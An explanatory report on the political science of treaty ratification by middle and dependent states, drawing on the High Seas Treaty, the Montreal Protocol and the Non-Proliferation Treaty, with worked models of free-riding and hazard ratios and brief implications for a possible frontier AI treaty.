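# Why middle and dependent states ratify multilateral treaties, and what this implies for frontier AI treaties

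## What ratification is and which states are middle or dependent

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states, governed by international law. Ratification is the act by which a state accepts such a treaty as legally binding, usually after some form of domestic approval. A few great powers, namely the United States, China and (when its members act as one) the European Union, can reward or punish many other states over a treaty. All other states must accept or reject a text that they could only partly influence. Some join at once, some wait for years and some never join. Political scientists have studied these decisions mostly for environmental, human-rights and arms-control treaties.

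The same decisions would determine how widely a frontier AI treaty applies. Such a treaty would be a binding agreement among states to limit, license or inspect the development of the most capable AI systems. None exists yet, so any conclusions about one drawn from older treaties are inferences.

### From negotiation to entry into force

The High Seas Treaty, an agreement on protecting marine life in waters that belong to no state, has recently gone through every stage of treaty-making. Diplomats usually call it the BBNJ Agreement, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction". The general rules for each stage come from an earlier United Nations treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

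The High Seas Treaty took almost two decades to negotiate, and its wording was fixed when it was adopted on 19 June 2023. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Adoption does not make a treaty binding, except for procedural clauses on matters such as signature and deposit.

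The treaty then opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and stayed open for two years, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. It drew 145 signatures, including Canada's in March 2024.

Domestic approval comes next, and each state has its own procedure. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* requires the foreign minister to lay a treaty before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days. Members can debate it and vote on a motion, but the government decides, unless the treaty requires new legislation, which Parliament must pass first. The government tabled the High Seas Treaty on 30 April 2026, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca (2026). Mexico's treaty law, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley sobre la Celebración de Tratados*,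 provides for a provisional signature that ratification must later confirm, and gives the Senate the power of approval.

A treaty normally binds a state towards other states once the state deposits its instrument of ratification, a formal document, with the depositary, which keeps the treaty's text and records. A cabinet decision or a Senate vote does not by itself have this effect. Canada deposited its instrument for the Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea on 23 September 2026, two and a half years after signing. It added a statement that the rules on marine genetic resources would not apply to material collected before the treaty bound it. Announcements and votes at home are easy to mistake for the deposit. The National Law Review, a legal news site, listed Germany among the states that had ratified the agreement in a count dated 24 March 2026, but the Dutch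 Treaty Database dates Germany's ratification to 22 September.

The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Most large treaties have a minimum participation rule, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states, or particular states, have ratified. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications and then a wait of 120 days. It reached 60 on 19 September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026. If a treaty doesn't specify how it enters into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention sets a much stricter default, under which every negotiating state must consent first. States that join later have a shorter wait. Canada's ratification, for example, took effect 30 days after it was deposited.

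A state that missed the signing period can join by accession, as Trinidad and Tobago did on 27 January 2026. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, and studies of ratification often count the two together.

The High Seas Treaty took two years and four months to go from signature to entry into force, which was quick for a multilateral environmental agreement. *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, from the French policy institute IDDRI, puts the average for recent agreements of this kind at four years, and at twice that for agreements about the ocean.

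### What a signature obliges a state to do

Unless a treaty provides that signature is enough, signing does not commit a state to carry the treaty out, or even to ratify it. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. For example, if two states sign a treaty to return each other's captured archives, they don't have to return anything before the treaty is in force, but they may not destroy the archives in the meantime. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

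A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it can back out simply by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, in 2000, and a new administration gave the United Nations this notice in 2002.

Signature still has uses. Manfred Elsig and Karolina Milewicz argue in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that it puts pressure on the national legislature, which then has to justify a refusal to the public and to treaty partners. They also mention that the Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute to keep a say in how the International Criminal Court developed. But signing is easy enough for states to do in a burst of enthusiasm. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from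 42 to 131, and many of those states were then slow to ratify.

Ratification is the usual measure of commitment partly for this reason and partly because it creates obligations and rights. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Only states that have ratified the High Seas Treaty can vote on its rules, as the campaign group High Seas Alliance stresses in *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The first conference of the parties is due in January 2027, and the right to vote there may help explain why seven states deposited their instruments in a single week of September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Ratification is also easy for researchers to track because depositaries publish the exact date of each one.

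The states that sign treaties most readily differ from those that ratify them most readily. Elsig and Milewicz ranked states by how readily they signed and ratified 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. Established Western democracies filled almost all of the top ten places for signature, while new democracies in Eastern Europe led the ranking for ratification. Using signatures to measure commitment would therefore have identified the wrong group. Ratification is also an imperfect measure, since a state can ratify a treaty and then not comply, or ratify one that requires nothing new of it.

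### Power and dependence

Two properties of a state matter most in the explanations of ratification that political scientists have tested, and they are easy to confuse.

Power here means the ability to affect what a treaty contains and whether it works. A middle state has enough resources to affect a treaty's terms but not enough to impose them. Which resources matter depends on the subject. A large fishing fleet, for example, gives a state influence in talks about the ocean but not in talks about landmines. For statistical work, researchers usually use general measures instead, such as the size of the economy or the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, industrial and military figures.

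A state is dependent on a stronger partner if it would lose much were that partner to withdraw trade, aid, technology or protection. Researchers often measure this by comparing trade with that partner to the size of the state's economy, though some consider all of a state's important partners together, as a dependence network.

Since a state can be high or low on either property, there are four combinations:

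| | Depends heavily on one partner | Spreads its ties more widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle state** | Canada | India |
| **Less powerful state** | Palau | Uruguay |

India has a huge population and a large economy. Its armed forces still rely a good deal on Russian equipment, but no single partner has as much leverage over it as the United States has over Canada. Palau is a Pacific state of fewer than 20,000 people, and the United States provides its defence and much of its aid. Uruguay is also small, but it sells to China, Brazil, the European Union and others, and China, the largest buyer, takes roughly a quarter of its exports. These placements are judgements, because both properties come in degrees and neither has an agreed cut-off.

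Canada and Mexico do not fit on a single scale from strong to weak. Canada has one of the world's ten or so largest economies and a seat in the G7. Mexico has around 130 million people and an economy in the top fifteen. Either can send a capable delegation and hold out for changes to a treaty's text. Yet in 2024 about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, and more than four-fifths of Mexico's, went to the United States. The relationship is also lopsided, since Canadian goods sold to the United States came to nearly a fifth of Canada's GDP that year, while American goods sold to Canada came to little more than 1 per cent of American GDP. Canada also shares its air defence with the United States, whereas Mexico's exposure lies more in trade, migration and remittances.

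Canada would be grouped with India if states were classified by power alone, and with Palau if they were classified by dependence alone. The first grouping suggests that Canada can bargain freely, and the second that it might look to Washington before acting. Both are partly right, and which matters more probably depends on how much the United States cares about the treaty.

A dependent state is exposed to pressure from its partner, but the partner may never apply any. Palau was the first state to ratify the High Seas Treaty, on 22 January 2024. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but, according to the National Law Review, had still not ratified it in the spring of 2026. Canada also ratified without the United States. So states that depend on a great power do not automatically imitate it, and whether dependence affects ratification at all needs to be tested.

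In this report, "middle state" refers only to a state's resources, so its interest in mediation does not affect whether it qualifies. Diplomats use the similar term "middle power" to present their countries as ones that build coalitions, mediate and support international organisations. Canadian officials have called Canada a middle power since the 1940s, and in 2013 Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia formed a group called MIKTA around the same idea.

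### How researchers study ratification

A count of a treaty's members on a given date doesn't distinguish states that will ratify later from states that never will. Researchers therefore use event history analysis, which follows each state from the time it could first ratify until it does so or the study ends. Elsig and Milewicz followed 193 states year by year from 1990 to 2008. They recorded a state that had not ratified a treaty by December 2008 as not having ratified yet, rather than as having refused permanently. Countries that came into existence during the period, such as the successor states of Yugoslavia, enter the data late.

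The quantity of interest is the hazard, the rate at which states that have not yet ratified do so. A hazard ratio is the factor by which some characteristic multiplies that rate. A ratio of 1 means no difference, a ratio above 1 means faster ratification and a ratio below 1 means slower. (Elsig and Milewicz write "hazard rate" for this ratio, which can confuse.)

An invented example shows how to read a hazard ratio. A state without a certain characteristic has a 10 per cent chance of ratifying in any year in which it is still outside the treaty, and the characteristic has a hazard ratio of 1.5. A state with the characteristic then has a chance of about 15 per cent a year (14.6, because the ratio multiplies a continuous rate). After five years, 41 per cent of the states without the characteristic will have ratified, and 55 per cent of those with it. After ten years the figures are 65 and 79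 per cent, and after twenty they are 88 and 96. A ratio of 1.5 therefore mostly means that states with the characteristic ratify sooner, not that half as many again end up inside the treaty, and the gap in membership eventually closes.

The ratio also does not measure the starting rate. If the other states' yearly chance of ratifying were 1 per cent instead of 10, then with the same ratio of 1.5, about 14 per cent of the favoured states would have ratified after ten years, against just under 10 per cent of the others. A treaty can therefore attract few members even when some characteristic has a large hazard ratio.

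Real ratification rates do not stay at a steady 10 per cent. The High Seas Treaty took 20 months to go from its first ratification to its sixtieth, then gained more than 20 parties in the four months before it entered into force, when IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* counted 83. It reached 100 eight months later. The Cox model, the usual tool in this literature, lets the underlying rate rise and fall freely and compares only states that have not yet joined at the same moment. Its main assumption is that the ratio between those states' rates stays roughly constant over time.

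Elsig and Milewicz report the effect of mission size per diplomat, which makes it easy to underestimate. Each extra diplomat at a state's mission to the UN in New York raises the rate of signature by only 0.8 to 1.9 per cent, but these increases compound. The rate for a state with 129 diplomats there, the largest mission in the data, is between 2.65 and 10.75 times the rate for a state with none, depending on what else the model includes.

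### Why a hazard ratio need not show a cause

A hazard ratio can show that states with some characteristic ratify faster, but not that the characteristic is the cause, because states that share one characteristic tend to share others. For example, Elsig and Milewicz counted the delegates each state sent to the negotiations of 13 prominent treaties. In their simplest model, which controlled only for a state's region and a treaty's subject, states that sent larger delegations ratified faster. The link disappeared once they added other features of the states, including how democratic and how rich each one was.

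The size of a state's UN mission and its material power correlate at 0.858, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The data therefore contain few powerful states with small missions or weak states with large ones, so a statistical model can barely separate the effects of the two. The number of delegates a state sends to a particular negotiation correlates with power at only 0.21, and it still predicts signature. Elsig and Milewicz take this as evidence that taking part in the drafting makes diplomats favour the text. The low correlation makes it less likely that delegation size is just a proxy for power, but it does much less to rule out the possibility that governments already keen on a treaty send more people to negotiate it.

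A shared shock can also be mistaken for imitation. The September 2001 attacks led states to sign the terrorism-financing convention at around the same time, but someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that they were copying one another.

The effect of dependence on ratification is also hard to isolate. The states that trade most with the European Union tend to be close to it and democratic, and in Elsig and Milewicz's data both European and more democratic states ratify faster anyway. Trade with the EU could therefore correlate with ratification even if the EU never pressured anyone. Researchers can control for region, wealth and type of government, or measure dependence at least a year before the ratification decision. But they cannot assign trading partners to states at random, so the statistics need support from case studies that show what a government was offered or threatened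 with, and what it did next.

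## What a state gains and loses by joining

The simplest explanation of ratification is that a government joins a treaty when it expects to be better off inside than outside. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out. Comparing membership with the outside option is different from asking whether the treaty is good for the state, though the two are easily confused. A state can gain a great deal from a treaty and still do better by staying out and leaving the work to others, or lose from a treaty and still do better by joining.

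### Free-riding

Some of a treaty's benefits reach every state, member or not. An intact ozone layer, for example, protects people everywhere from ultraviolet radiation. Other benefits go only to members, such as money from a fund, permission to trade in certain goods or a vote on later rules. Benefits that reach everyone give a state little reason to join, because a state that stays out loses only the small part that its own participation would add.

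Suppose that 30 identical states negotiate a treaty on air pollution. Joining costs a state 6, and each member's cuts bring a benefit of 1 to every state, including the member itself. If all 30 join, each receives 30, pays 6 and ends up 24 better off than with no treaty. But a state that stays out while the other 29 join receives 29 and pays nothing, which is 5 better than joining. Economists call this free-riding. The advantage of staying out is 5 however many others join, so if every government reasons this way, nobody joins and all of them forgo the 24.

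Most formal models of environmental treaties give similarly pessimistic results. According to Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa's survey *The Participation Dilemma* (2022), the classic models predict wide membership only for treaties with targets too low to solve the problem. Models that let states join at different times give more optimistic results.

The evidence suggests that free-riding exists but that something often outweighs it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted the ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties up to 2006. Treaties about internationally shared resources drew around 45 per cent fewer ratifications than treaties about domestic ones, such as a country's own wildlife, after allowing for the treaties' age, subject and design. Free-riding would produce that gap. Research by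 the political scientist Skyler Cranmer, as described by Ohio State University's Mershon Center, found that countries were less likely to ratify once others on their continent had done so, as one would expect if they were leaving the work to their neighbours. Yet one country's ratification encouraged another's much more often than it discouraged it.

### How members can make it costly to stay out

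One thing that can outweigh free-riding is a penalty on outsiders. Suppose the members in the pollution example restrict trade with non-members, so that each member costs an outsider 0.5. A state still receives the benefit of other countries' cuts either way, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. Joining costs 6 and the state's own participation brings it 1, so the net cost of joining is 5. If there are *n* other members, staying out costs 0.5*n*. Joining pays when

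0.5*n* > 6 − 1, which means *n* > 10.

Now suppose the state also receives a benefit worth 3 for joining, such as money or technology. This side payment lowers the net cost of joining to 2, so the state gains by joining once there are more than 4 other members.

| Other members | Cost of staying out | Joins without a side payment? | Joins with a side payment of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | No | No |
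| 5 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 11 | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |

The treaty now has a tipping point. If it has only three members, no other state wants to join, and the members would do better to leave. With twelve members, all the remaining states want to join, even though the states and their interests are the same in both cases.

Side payments can get a treaty past this point even if only some states receive them. If five states join for their own reasons, the sixth through eleventh will each join if paid. Once there are eleven members, the remaining states will join without payment. Payments totalling 18 to six states therefore bring in 25 states. The payments could then stop, and no member would gain by leaving.

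A state that expects to be offered payment later for joining a treaty has a reason to wait, and a state that would join anyway has a reason to deny it. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* uses game theory to analyse a version of this problem. Deep cooperation can weaken some states' outside options, and the others then have to compensate them. But states that are not vulnerable to this can claim to be, either to collect compensation or to avoid paying it. Uncertainty about which states are telling the truth makes deep cooperation harder to reach.

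The example also gives every member the same weight, which is unrealistic. A dependent state loses far more when its main partner restricts trade than when ten distant countries do, so that partner's ratification alone could be enough to make joining worthwhile.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to combine penalties for outsiders with side payments. It requires its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The earlier Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) promoted research but left restrictions to later protocols.

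Three parts of the protocol changed how joining compared with staying out. The first was a set of trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The restrictions also covered some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Only a few countries made CFCs, so a non-member without its own factories risked losing its supply. Non-members that did make CFCs risked losing customers. Both risks grew with each new member, as in the invented example.

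The Montreal Protocol made joining easier for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year by giving them a ten-year grace period before its limits applied. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay for the phase-out in developing ones.

The fund's timing is the best evidence that side payments mattered. China and India, which both expected demand for refrigerators to grow fast, had refused to join on the original terms. The members gave the fund 160 million dollars for its first three years and agreed to add as much as 80 million more as other countries joined, mainly with these two in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But in the same years the trade restrictions were taking effect, the scientific evidence was getting stronger and manufacturers were developing substitutes,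 so the dates alone don't show how much the money contributed.

Some states did not need financial aid to join. Mexico was the first to ratify the Montreal Protocol, in March 1988, a month before the United States and two years before the protocol's fund existed. It qualified for the grace period for developing countries, which made it easier to commit early.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties. No state has ever used its withdrawal clause, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the exit terms of older treaties. The tipping example predicts this once nearly every state has joined, but cheap substitutes for CFCs also removed most of the reason to leave.

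The trade restrictions worked because the members controlled goods that outsiders needed. Similar restrictions would work in a frontier AI treaty only if its members also controlled something outsiders needed, perhaps advanced chips.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up the right to nuclear weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. States differ much more in what they give up by joining than they do with CFCs. A state at peace with its neighbours loses almost nothing, but a state with a rival that might build a bomb could lose its best means of defence.

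The nuclear powers therefore had to decide what to offer each state. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that uniform terms would have to satisfy the most reluctant state, so all the others would get more than they needed. Separate deals avoid this excess but take a great deal of diplomacy. In his model, the nuclear powers do best by treating three groups of states differently. States that give up little by joining do so for what the treaty itself offers, states that give up a moderate amount also get bilateral deals, and the nuclear powers exclude and punish the states that would need too much persuading.

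The model starts with two rivals, each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The stakes of their rivalry are *z*, and building the weapons costs *c*. If neither builds them, both get 0, and if both do, both get −*c*. A state that builds them alone gets *z* − *c*, and its rival gets −*z*. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. If the rival has joined and complies, a state that joins and complies gets *a*, while one that stays out and arms gets *z* − *c* − *d*. It prefers to join when

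*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The condition is the same if the rival stays out. With a building cost of 2, the reward and the penalty must together be worth at least 3 when the stakes are 5, and at least 8 when the stakes are 10. Verdier adds a further penalty for members that cheat, because inspectors may not catch them.

His examples follow the model's three groups. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had no dangerous nuclear rivals and ratified quickly. Membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors and other peaceful uses. At first the treaty also let suppliers sell to non-members under inspections that covered only the plant involved. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, then demanded that non-members accept the same full inspections as members, so a buyer of fuel no longer gained anything by staying out.

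States with a moderate amount to lose by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed more inducement. Canada and Norway did not need their own nuclear weapons because the United States guaranteed the security of NATO members, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States stopped the purchase by promising to keep troops in the country and threatening to withhold reactor supplies. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which still had Soviet warheads on their territory after 1991, joined as non-nuclear states after American mediation and financial help.

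Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later renounced it. Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s. They joined after agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, as one would expect if the stakes of their rivalry had fallen.

These cases fit the model well, but inferring that a state had little to lose because it ratified quickly would be circular. A proper test needs a separate measure of what the state stood to lose. Verdier reports a statistical relation between states' potential losses, the bilateral incentives they received and their membership. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) cites several studies that link alliances with a superpower to ratification of the NPT, and several that link involvement in military disputes to staying out. The alliance result is ambiguous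 because an ally has less need of its own bomb but is also more exposed to pressure from its protector, and either could lead it to ratify.

Verdier also assumes that states believe the promises and threats, which is a strong assumption for a concession as hard to reverse as giving up nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the warheads, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The penalty for staying out can also weaken. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections.

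### Joining because the old situation has gone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state may freely join an agreement and still prefer the situation that existed before it. Scholars of international cooperation often infer the opposite from the state's decision to join. But some states can go ahead without the others, and doing so may remove the old situation from everyone's choices. The states left behind can then choose only between joining and exclusion. Gruber called the leading group's ability to do this "go-it-alone power", and the group can use it without threatening the others or even wanting them to suffer.

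One of his main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred the situation before Canada and the United States signed a free trade agreement in 1988. Once Canadian firms had better access to the American market, Mexico risked losing exports and investment to them, so it sought an agreement too. Canada then had a defensive reason to join the talks, because a separate deal between Mexico and the United States would have eroded its new advantage.

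The same result can occur in the pollution example. Suppose a state gets nothing from other countries' cuts, perhaps because the wind never carries their smoke there. Its payoff is 0 before the treaty. Once there are 12 members, its payoff is −6 if it stays out and −5 if it joins. It joins willingly, but it would have been better off if nobody had proposed the treaty. A state that valued the other members' cuts at 1 each would have a payoff of 7 as a member, so the same restrictions can leave one state worse off than before the treaty and another better off.

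Gruber's argument is hard to test because it depends on whether a government preferred an earlier situation to joining, and that situation no longer existed when it decided. Mexico's government also wanted a treaty to reassure foreign investors and make its market reforms hard to undo, so it might have sought free trade with the United States even if Canada had not done so first.

A leading group is also limited in what it can do alone. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on a political science blog, argues that powerful states write legal protections into the founding agreements of international organisations to win the support of weaker states, because cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate without their voluntary participation. Gruber's argument should therefore apply best where the leading group can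 get most of what it wants alone, as in a regional trade agreement, and less well to a ban that any sizeable outsider could undermine.

### Minimum participation rules

The first states to join a treaty with a tipping point take a risk. If too few others follow, they bear the costs of membership while the restrictions on outsiders remain too weak to persuade more states to join. A minimum participation rule removes most of this risk. If the pollution treaty took effect only at 12 members, a state could ratify first and owe nothing unless 11 others ratified too.

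Such a rule can reduce free-riding even without trade restrictions. In the earlier example, each of the 30 states loses 6 by joining and receives 1 from every member's cuts. With seven members, each member's net gain is 7 − 6 = 1. If the treaty requires seven ratifications and six states have ratified, the seventh gets 1 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, because there is no treaty without it, so it joins. The eighth would get 8 − 6 = 2 by joining but already gets 7 outside, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with seven members and 23 free-riders.

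If the rule required all 30 states to ratify, the treaty would fail if any one stayed out. Each state would choose between a net gain of 24 and nothing, so all would ratify. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, show that players who vote on the threshold in a similar game will choose the efficient number of members. In the example that number is 30, since each member's cuts cost it 6 and bring the 30 states a total benefit of 30.

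Minimum participation rules are common, but McEvoy and colleagues noted in 2015 that little was known about how well they worked. According to Bellelli and colleagues, Leinaweaver's study of 55 environmental agreements found that those with a threshold tended to attract more ratifications. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also argues that these rules make ratification easier. Its explanation starts from states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate, which is the early joiner's problem in the tipping example. However, a correlation between thresholds and ratifications would not show that thresholds increase ratification, because negotiators may set high thresholds for treaties they already expect to be popular.

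The number of ratifications a treaty needs to take effect may influence governments before it is reached. *Before Ratification* argues that a state that wants the treaty to take effect has a reason to make the required changes early, because doing so can persuade others to ratify. A state's policy may therefore change well before it ratifies.

However, a high threshold gives reluctant states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and several have refused, so it has never entered into force. The Antarctic Treaty states have had similar trouble with rules that every voting state must approve. They agreed by consensus on measures about tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009, but none has taken effect, according to *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026). In the 30-state example, unanimity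 worked only because the states were identical, and a single state with a cost of 31 would have blocked the treaty.

Many treaties therefore require ratification by states that matter to the problem, rather than by every state. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, but from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a threshold based on emissions, so once the United States had withdrawn, it could not take effect without Russia. A draft protocol before UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, has a financial threshold. It would require about 20 ratifications and a minimum total of promised contributions.

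The rule for when a treaty enters into force affects which states have leverage. If the rule counts ratifications, Palau's has the same weight as India's. A threshold based on consumption, emissions or money gives more weight to middle states with a large share of whatever it measures, and almost none to small states.

### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

The depth of a treaty is the amount of change it requires from its members. In the tipping example, a deeper treaty that raised the cost of joining from 6 to 10 would move the tipping point from 10 other members to 18. Many scholars conclude that negotiators must choose between a deep treaty and a popular one. A standard example is a plan to protect the Mediterranean, which won consensus after its negotiators removed any meaningful limits on dumping, but failed to reduce pollution.

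Bernauer and colleagues tested the idea on their 211 treaties. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and compared how many ratifications the treaties had received, adjusting for how long each had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
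| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties with precise targets tended to get fewer ratifications, but those with monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. They take this to mean that negotiators may not need to weaken a treaty to get states to join. They also acknowledge that much of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be nominal. If so, we can learn little from their result about how states would respond to inspectors with real powers.

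The figure for developing countries means that treaties offering them assistance drew about seven and a half times as many ratifications as similar treaties without it. The assistance alone probably didn't cause so large a difference. The treaties that offer it include the big United Nations conventions on climate and desertification, which had worldwide attention and gave almost every government some reason to join, unlike treaties on narrower subjects such as whaling. The model's predictions are also far off for some well-known treaties. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109 in the data, and 56 for the main treaty on pollution from ships, which had 26.

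Other studies disagree about how precise obligations affect ratification. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the same research, found only a small negative effect that was not statistically significant. Leinaweaver found that precise targets were associated with more ratifications, possibly because they make a commitment more credible. Spilker and Koubi found that states were less likely to ratify stricter agreements. The result for assistance is more consistent, and Bellelli and colleagues cite two further studies that support it. But both studies share authors with the study of 211 treaties, and at least one uses related data, so they are not fully independent of it.

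All these studies also have a selection problem. Researchers can count ratifications only for treaties whose negotiations succeeded, and negotiators usually soften a text until enough governments will accept it. The demanding treaties in the data are therefore ones that states were unusually willing to accept, so comparing them with weaker treaties will tend to understate how much demanding terms deter ratification. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never be negotiated at all.

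Weapons treaties are probably a closer guide to a frontier AI treaty, since what a state loses by giving up a weapon depends on what its rivals do. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* reports that from 1976 to 2020, states were slower to join treaties that imposed a high degree of obligation, though not every element of legal strictness slowed them.

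Membership of conventional weapons treaties does not closely track their depth either. Karlas counts 164 parties to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but only 125 to the older convention on certain conventional weapons, which mostly restricts weapons and lets states choose among its protocols. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions had 110 after 13 years. Many of the states that stayed out possess the weapons concerned. A long list of members may consist largely of states that gave up little by joining, while the states whose behaviour the treaty was meant to change remain outside.

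## Influence over the terms of a treaty

Governments write a treaty's text, and a state that won the clauses it wanted has more reason to ratify than one that must accept or reject what others wrote. Influence over the terms might therefore help explain which states join. Comparing membership with the outside option treats the text as fixed, so it doesn't account for this influence.

In *Cooperation by Treaty* (2016), Milewicz and Snidal base their theory of ratification on the premise that states prefer treaties they can shape. Shaping a treaty takes power, since governments make concessions mainly to states whose membership matters to them. It also takes independence from the United States, since a state that relies on Washington will find it hard to insist on terms that Washington dislikes. States with both, which the paper calls "multilateral powers", should therefore ratify most readily.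 Weak or dependent states should be less keen to ratify because they can't change much, although the United States may press them to join.

Milewicz and Snidal expect multilateral powers to support treaties most where the United States does not lead, because its absence gives them more influence over the terms. In the tipping example, by contrast, each missing member gives other states less reason to join, so the absence of the world's largest economy should discourage them.

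### How Milewicz and Snidal tested the argument

The study covers 66 multilateral treaties, from the United Nations Charter of 1945 to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. They deal with human and labour rights, security, the environment and general international law. The most relevant results come from the treaties that the United States had not ratified, such as the Kyoto Protocol, the Rome Statute and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. For this group, the data cover 152 states and 2,123 ratifications between 1949 and 2000.

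The index of power combines military, economic and social measures, including literacy and the number of physicians, and scores each state relative to the United States. The average score is 1.39 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so most states have similar scores.

They measure independence by trade:

independence = 1 − (US share of the state's trade − the state's share of US trade)

A state that does 45 per cent of its trade with the United States and accounts for 5 per cent of American trade has an independence score of 1 − (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.6. A state that does no trade with the United States scores 1. The formula includes the state's share of American trade because a state is less exposed if the United States also relies on it. The average score is 0.88.

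### A worked example

One model in the Milewicz and Snidal appendix gives hazard ratios of 0.05 for power, 0.01 for independence and 47.26 for the two multiplied together. Read alone, the 0.01 suggests that independence almost stops a state from ratifying. But that figure applies only to a state with a power score of zero, and no state in the data scores that low. For any other state, the effect of independence depends on how powerful the state is. If *P* is its power, raising its independence by an amount *d* multiplies its rate of ratification by

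(0.01 × 47.26^*P*)^*d*.

Raising independence from 0.6 to 1.0 makes *d* equal to 0.4. The table applies the formula to a state of average power and to states two standard deviations below and above the average. The published 0.01 is rounded, so the unrounded value could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The last column gives the results across that range.

| Power | Rate multiplied by | Range allowed by rounding |
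|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (low) | 0.9 | 0.69 to 1.06 |
| 1.39 (average) | 1.35 | 1.02 to 1.59 |
| 1.65 (high) | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

Independence is associated with much faster ratification among powerful states. For weak states, even the direction of the association is uncertain, because the range includes values above and below 1. The ranges account only for rounding, and statistical uncertainty would widen them.

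In the earlier example of states with a 10 per cent yearly chance of ratifying, a ratio of 2.0 would raise the share that had ratified after five years from 41 to 65 per cent. Democracy matters at least as much. Across the models, a fully democratic state ratifies 2.2 to 3.1 times as fast as a highly autocratic one.

In the same figures, the effect of power depends on independence. Moving from low to high power multiplies the ratification rate by about 1.6 for a state with an independence score of 1, but by about 0.7 for a state with a score of 0.6. Among states that trade heavily with the United States, the more powerful ones therefore ratify these treaties more slowly. Canada and Mexico are the obvious examples of powerful but dependent states, but the result did not change when Milewicz and Snidal left both out.

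The result also held when trade with the United States as a share of GDP replaced the original trade measure, and in repeated random resamples of the original treaties. Purely military measures of power, however, had no significant effect. Controlling for whether a state is in Western Europe weakened the result but did not remove it. The multiplier for powerful states fell from about 2.0 to about 1.4, so a good part of the pattern may be European.

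### Objections to the study

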